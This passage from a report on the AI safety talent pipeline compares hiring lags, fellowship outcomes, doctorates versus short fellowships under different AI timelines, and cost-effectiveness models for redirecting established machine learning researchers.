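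The hiring process can take a large part of a year. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who run organisations or work on recruitment. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. The 18 professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, mostly outside research, so their difficulties are weak evidence about how long a research engineer would wait. They do show that experience does not guarantee a quick start.

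Employers are more encouraging about people who already have the right skills. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people running top organisations in the field. Several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, can learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship to get hired for roles other than technical research. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. A policy adviser or operations manager might therefore need only a few months of study, plus the time it takes to get hired.

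Job advertisements suggest a higher bar, although the evidence is thin. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an undated tally of 69 AI safety vacancies, found that only 11 stated a minimum amount of experience. The median minimum among those 11 was four years.

### How many recruits reach research at all

The lags above cover only people who became productive researchers. A funder also needs to know how many recruits drop out, since a programme with a one-year lag is a poor investment if hardly any participants go on to do research.

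In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% doing so independently, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Because more than half of the alumni didn't respond, the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. The same reasoning gives a range of 31% to 85% for publications. The true figures are probably nearer the middle of these ranges than either end.

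MATS has since reported a similar result for a larger group. When advertising its 2026 summer programme, it said that about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security. LASR Labs claims 90% for its own alumni. These figures are more recent than the 2024 survey but add little to it, because both organisations gave them in recruitment notices without explaining who was counted.

MATS picks the most promising applicants, many of whom would have found their way into the field anyway, so a high percentage doesn't prove that the fellowship shortened anyone's lag. Among alumni who responded in 2024, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 24% said it came out at least a month sooner, including 10% who said more than six months. But respondents can't be sure what they would have done otherwise. A better test would be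 to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how long they took to publish.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into part-time or short project teams with a mentor, has a more independent record of what happened to its participants. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the careers of 101 people from three of its online camps instead of relying on those who chose to answer a survey. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or its continuation. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

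Their survey, by contrast, reached only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants. Four of them said that the camp had been pivotal, which is 16.7% of respondents but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else did. Holton and Yagudin put the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of Arb Research, which carried it out, are former participants, but the estimate is low enough that it is hard to dismiss as advertising.

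The camp assessment covers whether people became researchers but has little on how soon. AI Safety Camp later counted 43 jobs and 10 organisations among its alumni. It also quoted one alumnus, Ariel Gil, who guessed in January 2025 that finding a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. That is one person's estimate, but it is about the effect one might hope for from a programme that gives newcomers their first project.

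### Becoming a research lead

There is no good survey of how long people take to become research leads in AI safety. The closest official figures are for doctorates, which train people to work independently. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, covers everyone who earned such a degree in 2024. The 1,772 graduates in computer science took a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme, which is close to the six years assumed earlier. They took a median of 6.8 years from the start of graduate school and 8.0 years from their bachelor's degree, and their median age was 30.4.

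These data are much better than any fellowship's. The survey is a census, and in 2024 NCSES tried to reach all 58,131 people who received a research doctorate from 459 American institutions. But it leaves out students who quit or were still working on their degrees. Doctorates in some other countries are also shorter, often three or four years.

A doctorate is an imperfect proxy for readiness to lead. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that organisations were short of senior people to supervise newcomers. They found research taste especially hard to teach, meaning the ability to spot a promising direction, choose a project of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. They also said that three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. They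 did not estimate how long research taste takes to develop, but if three months is often too short to recognise it, a fellowship is probably too short to teach it.

Some recruits become productive much faster. MATS says 10% of its alumni from before 2025 co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. MATS had been running for three and a half years when it published that figure, so all of these founders went from starting the fellowship to co-founding a start-up in less time than that. Kidd returned to the idea of near-term AI risk around 2020, during a physics doctorate, and was co-leading MATS by late 2022. However, founders are not always good research leads, and both Kidd and Hobbhahn had years of scientific training before they entered the programme.

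AI tools could shorten or lengthen these lags. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get more out of coding agents than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. A recruit may therefore produce a first experiment sooner than the 2024 fellows did, but have to show more judgement before being hired.

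### Estimates by starting point

The table gives low, central and high lags for four kinds of recruit, measured from first contact with AI safety. The undergraduate has about two years of study left. The machine learning doctorate holder has recently finished the degree or is close to finishing. This category excludes senior researchers who already run a group. The figures apply only to people who reach the milestone.

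The central estimate is that a new graduate takes just over 15 months to make a first contribution: three months of part-time study, six months of applying and waiting, and six and a half months of supervised research. One rejection extends this to nearly two years. Justis's estimate of about a year therefore looks right for software engineers and people with machine learning doctorates, while Leong's five years is closer to what an undergraduate needs.

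Which row to use depends on whom the money supports. A funder who pays for a fellow's supervised project can reasonably assume a lag of six months, because the fellow has already done the studying and waiting. A funder who recruits new graduates should assume about two years. With a two-year median for transformative AI, the longer lag lowers the share of value kept from 84% to 50%.

The three cells marked M are based on measured intervals. The six months for a new graduate is roughly the length of the 2024 MATS programme and extension, and the three months for a machine learning doctorate holder is the length of a LASR Labs project. Both figures come from groups with mixed backgrounds and assume that the recruit starts a project immediately. The eight years is the American median time from bachelor's degree to computer science doctorate, and the assumption that people become ready to lead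 at about that point is a judgement. The cells marked J are based entirely on judgement.

| Starting point | Milestone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | First contribution | 1 year (J) | 4 years (J) | 8 years (J) |
| New graduate | First contribution | 6 months (M) | 2 years (J) | 5 years (J) |
| Software engineer | First contribution | 3 months (J) | 1 year (J) | 3 years (J) |
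| Machine learning doctorate | First contribution | 3 months (M) | 9 months (J) | 2 years (J) |
| Undergraduate | Research lead | 5 years (J) | 10 years (J) | 15 years (J) |
| New graduate | Research lead | 4 years (J) | 8 years (M) | 12 years (J) |
| Software engineer | Research lead | 3 years (J) | 6 years (J) | 10 years (J) |
| Machine learning doctorate | Research lead | 1 year (J) | 3 years (J) | 7 years (J) |

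## Doctorates and short fellowships as training routes

A new graduate who wants to become an AI safety researcher can spend three to seven years on a doctorate, or a few months on a fellowship before looking for a job. Both routes involve doing research under someone more experienced. Fellows usually have a result to show much sooner, but doctoral students have far longer to learn which problems are worth working on.

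### What a doctoral student does

Many doctoral programmes in machine learning take applications in December for the following September, so someone who applies now would start in autumn 2027. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an essay for people who have just finished a short programme, estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work. Applicants need three letters of recommendation, and good programmes look for applicants who can show they can already do research.

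Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, although American students often spend much of the first year or two in classes. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Gleave suggests that students begin by carrying out other people's ideas, with close help from a junior professor or an older student, until they can run experiments and write them up well. Meanwhile, they keep a list of their own ideas and turn the best into proposals of a page or two. After the first year or two they work mainly on those, and later they try to build their projects into an agenda.

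Advisers help mainly by giving fast feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell straight away whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week gets weekly judgements instead of two a year, and can learn to predict them. Gleave thinks this is how people learn to generate and choose research ideas.

### What a fellow does

The shortest programmes are courses. BlueDot Impact runs a 30-hour course on current safety techniques and a separate 30-hour sprint in which participants attempt a small technical contribution. ARENA, a full-time bootcamp in London, lasts four or five weeks. Its participants build and train a small language model, study reinforcement learning, write tests of what models can do, and finish with a week-long project. Graduates have the engineering skills for a research project but very little experience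 of working on one.

Fellowships are organized around a research project. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page says fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their results at the end. At LASR Labs, participants spend the first week comparing possible projects before joining a team to write a paper.

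Fellows usually have less freedom than doctoral students to choose a topic. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Freedom at MATS varies by mentor. In autumn 2026, mentors working on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows choose the tactics, while one biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to define their own project. But a doctoral student's freedom also depends on the supervisor, especially if the supervisor hired the student to work on a particular grant.

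### Selection, supervision and cost

Both routes are hard to get into. About 6% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 got an offer, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the selection. A language model first removed 212 people who clearly fell short. MATS then used scores from a language model to cut the remaining 1,991 applicants to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those. A commenter on the essay about applying for doctorates said that Britain's AI doctoral training centres accept about 10% of applicants.

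A fellowship rejection is weak evidence of how good a researcher someone would be. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The analysis covers only people who got in, so applications may better distinguish strong from weak candidates across the full applicant pool. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that the people who received offers were the best applicants.

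Doctoral students get more supervision than fellows, mainly because a doctorate lasts longer. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week gets about 12 hours in a twelve-week programme. A doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour in 45 weeks of the year gets about 250 hours over the American median of 5.7 years. Gleave considers an hour every other week the minimum most people need, and both routes usually provide it. But a doctoral student can bring a supervisor perhaps twenty times as many ideas and failed experiments.

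A short fellowship costs less per person than a doctorate but more per month. On mid-2026 terms, an Anthropic fellow costs about $125,000 for four months, roughly half in stipend and half in computing, excluding mentors' time. If an American doctorate costs $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads, the total would be about $510,000, as much as four of these fellowships but only a quarter as much per month.

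A safety donor may pay none of that $510,000, because universities and public research grants fund many doctorates. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, called doctorates the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have one. The essay points out that the student may take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone uninterested in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher anyway. Helping someone win a university-funded place could therefore be one of the cheapest ways for a donor with a fixed budget to produce a researcher, even if the total cost is high.

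### The growth of short programmes

Fellowships have grown quickly since 2024. According to Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Anthropic launched its programme in December 2024 as a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 places. The programme now lasts four months, runs several times a year and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

MATS was already large and has kept expanding. It reported 446 alumni when it advertised its summer 2026 programme and 631 when it advertised the one that starts in January 2027. That is an increase of 185 in less than a year, in a field that Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 to have two to three thousand full-time workers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, with a dip to 878 in between. MATS moved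 to three fellowships a year in autumn 2026 and has since taken applications for a new MATS Residency that will begin in early 2027.

Other organisations have started or expanded programmes too. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* brings people to a research centre in Berkeley for five months. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that OpenAI set up a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes a remote programme with only six places, run with the AI Alignment Foundation.

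The table gives recent terms, with stipends converted to a total for the whole programme. Anthropic's figure is for safety fellows who started in mid-2026. It advertises a higher total, about $80,000, for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027. Most of these programmes also pay for some combination of housing, meals, travel and computing.

| Programme | Length | Places | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
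| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | About 30 | None, but covers living and travel costs |
| AE Studio | 8 weeks | 6 | $12,000 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | About 25 | £6,000–8,000 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About 120 | $19,200 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Teams of 3–4 | £15,000 |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | About $65,000 (mid-2026) |
| Constellation | 5 months | — | $42,000 |

Pay has risen even within the past year. MATS paid $15,000 for summer 2026 and will pay $19,200 for summer 2027. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its summer 2026 programme (Nawab, 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*) and £15,000 for the next one. Programmes would have little reason to raise pay if they had more good applicants than they could use, so they are probably competing with each other and with industry for the strongest people.

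Some fellowships are getting longer. MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, up from four months in 2024, and accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for one. A fellow who takes the longest extension spends well over a year in the programme. Anthropic, by contrast, cut its programme from six months to four.

### Why fellowships grew

Fellowship organisers have rarely cited short timelines as their reason for running the programmes. When Anthropic announced its pilot, it said the field needed a broader pool of researchers and that many talented people were unsure how to move into it. MATS said it added a third yearly intake to expand capacity for research and training. Constellation comes closest to citing timelines, saying that AI is advancing at unprecedented speed.

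Timelines influence at least one organiser's thinking. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution around the start of 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gave 2033 as a rough median for artificial general intelligence, with a 20% chance by 2028. Kidd compared MATS to an index fund that backs many approaches, but wanted to concentrate on what happens before 2033. Most fellowships could pay off under that forecast, but so could many doctorates, so the forecast supports running fellowships but doesn't explain why they have multiplied.

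Demand from employers explains more. Over 35% of Anthropic's fellows have gone on to work there full time, so the programme also serves as a long job trial. Constellation likewise expects many fellows to join the organisations that supply its mentors. An employer learns far more from working with someone for four months than from a few interviews, and it also gets a research project.

The shortage of mentors is probably another reason to favour short programmes. A researcher at an AI company can mentor someone for an hour a week for three months without leaving their job, but cannot easily commit to supervising someone for six years and usually cannot award a degree. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, most of whom need to take only one or two people at a time.

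Funding has pushed in the same direction. The essay on applying for doctorates, written in late 2024, says that grants for independent research had become much harder to get. MATS surveyed fellows from its winter 2023–24 programme about what they would otherwise have done that winter. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, compared with 13% for taking classes. Fellows could choose more than one answer, but the results suggest that fellowships replaced unsupervised research more often than study.

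It is unclear whether funding for safety doctorates rose or fell over the same period. Universities and governments pay for most doctorates and do not generally record which students work on AI safety, so there is no reliable total to compare with spending on fellowships. Applicant figures don't settle the question either. The share of MATS applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, then fell to a recorded 8% in the tenth, for summer 2026. That fall may not be real, because the education levels listed for the tenth cohort add up to only 75% of applicants. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 48% of fellows were studying for a degree and 10% already had a doctorate. Many people evidently use a fellowship to supplement or redirect a university education, so growth in fellowships need not mean fewer doctorates.

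### The case against a doctorate

Students can leave a doctorate early, which weakens the most obvious objection to it, the length of the commitment. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how its author planned, before enrolling, to reassess the doctorate later, and left after becoming unhappy and losing faith in the work's impact. It says many more students should do the same, and that they stay partly because leaving feels like failure. The essay on applying for doctorates warns that leaving may upset the adviser and harm the safety community, presumably because a professor who has lost one student to a safety job may be slower to accept the next.

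Limited access to computing power and leading models restricts what a student can study. University researchers generally can't inspect the inner workings of the best closed models, and they can rarely afford large training runs. The former doctoral student called this "a medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model of around seven billion parameters, but somebody with more computing power has to like the result enough to try it at scale. These limits matter less for understanding models' internals, finding ways to break their safeguards or building benchmarks. Still, the former student often had ideas that seemed not worth pursuing for lack of computing power, and such abandoned projects don't appear in publication records.

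Fellows have less of an advantage here than it might seem. MATS will give technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in early 2027, and Anthropic and Constellation provide about $15,000. But according to Anthropic's advertisement for its mid-2026 cohorts, fellows there mainly use open-source models and public interfaces that anyone can pay for. So fellows gain a computing budget and regular conversations with people who work on the leading models, more than access to the models themselves. A funder could give a doctoral student the same computing budget.

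The conversations are harder to replace, because people inside AI companies hear about new safety problems as they arise and can try out a solution directly. The former student argues that academics often have to guess which problems matter, choose ones that will make a popular paper, and then spend years on them. Gleave partly agrees, saying that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but that most programmes do very little to teach them to judge whether it matters for safety. Gleave recommends making up for this with safety conferences, internships and time at a hub where safety researchers work.

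Research employers don't usually require a doctorate. Anthropic tells prospective fellows that they don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers, and the former student notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at both Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. But Gleave's impression is that most research leads at AI companies have doctorates. Both claims can be true, because doctoral programmes select people who might have become leads without the degree. A doctorate matters more for people who want to become professors, and it helps in government, where agencies tend to rely on credentials when they can't judge technical ability.

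Doctoral students are also often unhappy, as both Gleave and the former student acknowledge. Gleave replies that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits may be just as unhappy, since open-ended research is hard everywhere. This impression is anecdotal, and it doesn't help a student choosing between a doctorate and a well-managed engineering job, which Gleave thinks is often better for mental health.

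### The case for a doctorate

Gleave's argument is only about research leads, so it is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Gleave thinks most people who contribute to AI safety should not do a doctorate, and that a strong engineer would learn to build and run experiments faster on a good team at a company.

The alternatives to a doctorate give people less practice at developing their own ideas. Research engineers in companies mostly work on agendas that managers set. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and Gleave worried that their staff were too junior to mentor well. That worry should be weaker now, since people who joined a few years ago have become more experienced. Independent researchers can choose their own topics, but they usually work alone and may wait months to learn that an idea was bad. A doctorate provides several years of funding and a mentor who wants the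 student to publish and build a reputation.

The quality of the training depends heavily on the adviser. One commenter told Gleave that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a bad adviser. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisers but thought the conclusion went too far. Even an ordinary doctorate teaches people to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these practices missing from the work of safety researchers who have neither done a doctorate nor had close mentoring from an experienced researcher.

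The former doctoral student accepts much of Gleave's case and lists building research taste as a good reason to do a doctorate. They disagree mainly about how often students get useful feedback. Gleave pictures an adviser at a top department who can judge an idea immediately, while the former student describes a weekly meeting with someone who may know little about the topic. A prospective student can largely find out what feedback to expect by asking the adviser's current students, as both writers recommend.

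Doctorates also offer stability, usually through several years of funding and, for foreign students, a visa. Anthropic could not sponsor visas for its fellows in 2026, although MATS could help with them. For someone without the right to work in the United States or Britain, a doctorate may be the only one of these routes that leads to a long stay.

### How much the choice depends on timelines

Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought AI timelines should have little influence on the decision. In early 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, the chance of arrival after January 2029 was 45% (41/91), so a career delayed by six years would keep 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the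 career a bit more than twice as valuable.

Lawsen argued that even this overstates the drawbacks of a doctorate. Students produce research during the doctorate, and Collin Burns, for example, wrote an influential paper in the second year. Someone who skips the doctorate also spends the first couple of years learning the basics and may end up on a different career path, so a fair comparison should account for the time both careers take to mature.

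To compare a doctorate with a short fellowship, suppose that an established research contributor, someone who carries out projects that others set, produces one unit of work a year, and that a research lead produces three. A doctoral student produces a quarter of a unit a year in the first two years, half a unit in the next two and three-quarters in the last two, then graduates and becomes either a contributor or a lead. A fellow produces work at a rate of half a unit a year for six months, then takes a job as a contributor, with a 20% chance of becoming a lead after eight years. On both routes, work counts until transformative AI arrives or twenty years have passed.

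The table shows how likely a doctoral graduate must be to become a lead if the two routes are to be equally valuable. It uses the same constant yearly chance of arrival as the earlier calculations.

| Timeline forecast | Chance needed | Chance needed if research during the doctorate counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year median | Doctorate always loses | Doctorate always loses |
| Five-year median | 51% | 86% |
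| Twelve-year median | 34% | 52% |
| Even mix of two and twelve years | 42% | 66% |

With a twelve-year median timeline, the doctorate is better than the short fellowship if it raises the chance of becoming a research lead from 20% to more than 34%. With a two-year median, it is worse even if every graduate becomes a lead, producing about 2.1 units compared with the fellowship's 2.7. This fits Gleave's rule of thumb that learning to be a research lead takes around five years, so trying to become one looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away.

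The results depend on made-up values for how useful people are, but the result for a two-year median timeline is robust to changes in them. If a lead were worth five contributors instead of three, the chance of a graduate becoming a lead needed for the doctorate to win would fall to 25% with a twelve-year median. With a two-year median, the doctorate would still narrowly lose even if every graduate became a lead.

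Lawsen's claim therefore holds for people with long or very uncertain timelines. Moving from a twelve-year median to a five-year one raises the required chance by 17 percentage points, and the difference between a good and a bad supervisor could easily matter more. Someone confident that transformative AI is about two years away should not start a doctorate for what comes after it. A commenter on Lawsen's post proposed a sensible middle position, that the shorter someone's timelines are, the better a doctorate should suit them before they start one.

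Another commenter raised a more serious problem. Like Ord, they thought that work done now may be worth more than the same work later because the field is still small, and they added that some research has to be done in sequence. They estimated that each year's delay could make community-building work 10–20% less valuable. If all safety work done a year earlier were worth 10% more, the chance needed with a twelve-year median would rise from 34% to 56%. If it were worth 20% more, the chance needed would be 96%, and hardly any doctorate would be worth starting.

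Lawsen replied that some effects work the other way. People will understand dangerous systems better just before those systems arrive, and research leads may become more valuable as the field fills with junior people who need direction. A doctorate also removes the least experienced years of an ordinary career rather than delaying the whole career. These are good reasons to doubt a premium as high as 20% for future leads, although nobody has measured the right figure. That figure deserves as much of a prospective student's attention as the AI timeline does.

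The comparison also leaves out the option to change course. Lawsen points out that leaving a doctorate is easier than starting one later, but that it is too late to leave if the evidence for short timelines is the arrival of transformative AI itself.

### Whether short programmes can supply research leads

Critics of the shift towards fellowships can point out that it mostly produces junior researchers, while organisations told MATS that they lack senior people to supervise junior staff. LASR Labs itself says that learning which projects are promising often takes many years, and its first week of comparing projects is only an introduction.

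But organisations have wanted junior researchers too. MATS distinguishes "iterators", who develop an existing agenda through experiments, from "connectors", who define new agendas and often found organisations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of its interview with Kidd, employers have historically wanted iterators most, though this was starting to change as organisations grew and AI coding tools made engineering easier. Fellowships were therefore a reasonable response to demand at the time, but they may fit demand less well a few years from now.

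Some fellows become leads without a doctorate in between. Aryan Bhatt worked with a mentor from Redwood Research during Astra, later joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began the scenario that became *AI 2027* during the same fellowship and then co-founded the AI Futures Project. Constellation chose these people for its website, so their cases don't show how common this path is. Bhatt's case suggests that a fellowship can begin a longer apprenticeship if the mentor's organisation hires the fellow.

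A doctorate doesn't reliably produce leads either. Gleave says many students waste their freedom on safe, incremental work, and according to the essay on applying for doctorates, leading an agenda is not the most common outcome for graduates. The 34–51% chance in the table is therefore hard for the average student to meet, though a strong student with a good adviser could plausibly exceed it.

People can also combine the routes. Gleave thinks a year or two as a research contributor can be a good start for a future lead, because people often learn engineering skills faster in a company and can then work independently sooner as doctoral students. A fellow can get a recommendation letter and find out whether they enjoy research. Someone who starts at MATS in January 2027 could apply for doctorates this month and decide in September whether to go.

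Funders who want more leads can also pay for longer supervision outside universities. MATS pays fellows $7,680 a month during its extension, so a full year costs about $92,000 in stipend, plus computing and mentoring. That is much less than a doctorate costs. If the median forecast for transformative AI is two years away, a fellow has about a 65% chance of finishing both the fellowship and a year-long extension before it arrives. The extension will produce more leads only if fellows spend it developing and testing their own ideas, since another year on a mentor's project would mostly make them better contributors.

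## Redirecting established machine learning researchers

An established machine learning researcher already has most of what a doctorate or fellowship is meant to provide. A professor, for example, can choose problems, run experiments and supervise students, and usually has a research group, some computing power and enough of a reputation that people read their papers. Such a professor mainly needs to change topic to contribute to AI safety.

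Redirecting established researchers saves the most time when the goal is to produce research leads. By the earlier estimates, someone with a machine learning doctorate takes about nine months to make a first contribution but about three years to become a lead. A professor who already runs a group can skip most of those three years, and the group's students can move into safety research as well. If two of the students are about to choose thesis topics, persuading one professor could start two safety projects within months.

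Changing topic still takes time, because existing grants and half-finished papers can occupy a group for a year. Gleave's worry that academic training rarely teaches people to judge what matters for safety also applies to professors.

### Ways to change what researchers work on

A workshop at a major conference gives researchers a deadline and an audience for work on a new topic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran one on machine learning safety at NeurIPS and gave awards to authors who analysed existential risk in an appendix. Authors could submit much the same papers as before, but had to think about how their work related to catastrophe. CAIS also held a social at NeurIPS, where researchers could talk about safety without having to write anything.

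Prizes pay for results on a set problem. Entrants to the Trojan Detection Challenge had to work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a trigger. The Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* describes SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 for benchmarks that measure or reduce AI risks, in eight prizes of $20,000 or $50,000. Such contests can attract people who would never apply for a safety job, but they may go back to their old topic when the competition ends.

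Computing credits make safety experiments cheaper than other experiments. According to *Compute Cluster*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives safety researchers free use of 256 A100 graphics processors, with staff to help them. By its own count, CAIS had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers through the cluster by the end of 2024. Some of those researchers would have worked on safety anyway, so the count doesn't show how many changed topic.

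A residency gives a researcher new colleagues for a few months. A professor on sabbatical at a safety organisation can hear about unpublished problems and test ideas on people who know those problems well, without giving up a permanent post. Residencies probably suit researchers who are already interested in safety, since few professors would use a sabbatical to work on a subject they doubted.

Grants can pay for a larger change because they cover students' and postdoctoral researchers' salaries. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how the length and size of hypothetical grants would change their research strategy. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers care less about speed. A generous five-year award might therefore be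 a poor way to get results by 2028, though it could encourage a tenured professor to try something new.

Government funding calls combine several of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The UK government said it would offer research grants, computing and venture capital for start-ups. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* page says recipients can also discuss ideas with an expert researcher.

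Applying for funding can change a project. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would help. It then funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project.

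Some of the grantees are well-known academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study the economics of rules, incentives and information, will work with colleagues to apply that research to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. These researchers are applying methods they already know to a new problem, so they can start sooner than someone who has to learn both. At least one grantee, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, was already working on safe AI.

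Public calls may also not be repeated. The institute said it would take applications for another round in summer 2026, but it now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely this year. Other funders have filled part of the gap. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals by May 2026 for grants of up to $5 million over one to three years. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists a joint call on the risks from interactions among many AI agents, with awards of up to $1 million and an August deadline. A professor who needs two attempts to win a grant could easily lose a year.

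### Counting quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 CAIS published models comparing the cost-effectiveness of programmes for professionals and programmes for students. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than the hours spent on it.

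For each participant, the model calculates

research years = role × ability × total over 60 years of (time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

It does this once with the programme and once without it. The difference, multiplied by the number of participants, is the benefit.

Two of CAIS's simplified examples show why programmes for professionals can produce more research per dollar than programmes for students. In the first, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work for 58 years on a relevant topic because of the programme. The expected gain is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 58 per million dollars. In the second, $100,000 reaches 100 working researchers, each of whom moves 1% of their work to a relevant topic for 60 years. The gain is only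 0.6 research years per researcher, but reaching each one costs $1,000 instead of $20,000, so the programme produces 600 research years per million dollars.

The full models replace these assumptions step by step. For an undergraduate, the model multiplies the chances of pursuing safety seriously, perhaps getting into a top doctoral programme, and then getting a job at a strong research institution. Working researchers have already passed these steps. CAIS values a professor at ten research scientists, and an engineer or current doctoral student at a tenth of a research scientist. It then adjusts for ability and topic, and finally for productivity, people leaving AI, and the lower value it puts on later research.

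| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
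| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social scored high mainly because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge. The workshop and social also attracted many professors. The challenge attracted more engineers, who CAIS assumed would not change their later research. It did barely better than undergraduate stipends, so a programme for professionals isn't automatically better than one for students.

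A funder can't spend a million dollars on the NeurIPS social and still get that rate, because NeurIPS happens only once a year and a limited number of people will come. CAIS estimated that a workshop with $75,000 less in awards would produce 7,000 research years per million dollars, about twice the rate of the original workshop. It estimated 9,900 research years per million dollars for a prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but smaller and on a topic CAIS considers more important.

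### How the value of early research changes the ranking

CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. Like Ord, it thinks work is more valuable while a field is small, and it adds that new topics often grow exponentially. CAIS thinks that if work on understanding models' internals had begun a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. It considers even a 30% discount plausible.

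If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, work done in eight years is worth about a sixth as much as work done now. Eight years is roughly how long a student about to start the third year of an undergraduate degree would need to finish a doctorate. If better models and concepts instead make research 20% more valuable each year, the later work is worth 4.3 times as much as today's.

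This choice can change how the programmes rank. If later research is worth at least as much as today's, undergraduate stipends can rank above every other programme, including the social. The student group ranks first among the student programmes when early research matters most, because some of its members are already doctoral students, but it ties for last when later research matters most. The professional programmes always rank in the same order because they all affect research immediately.

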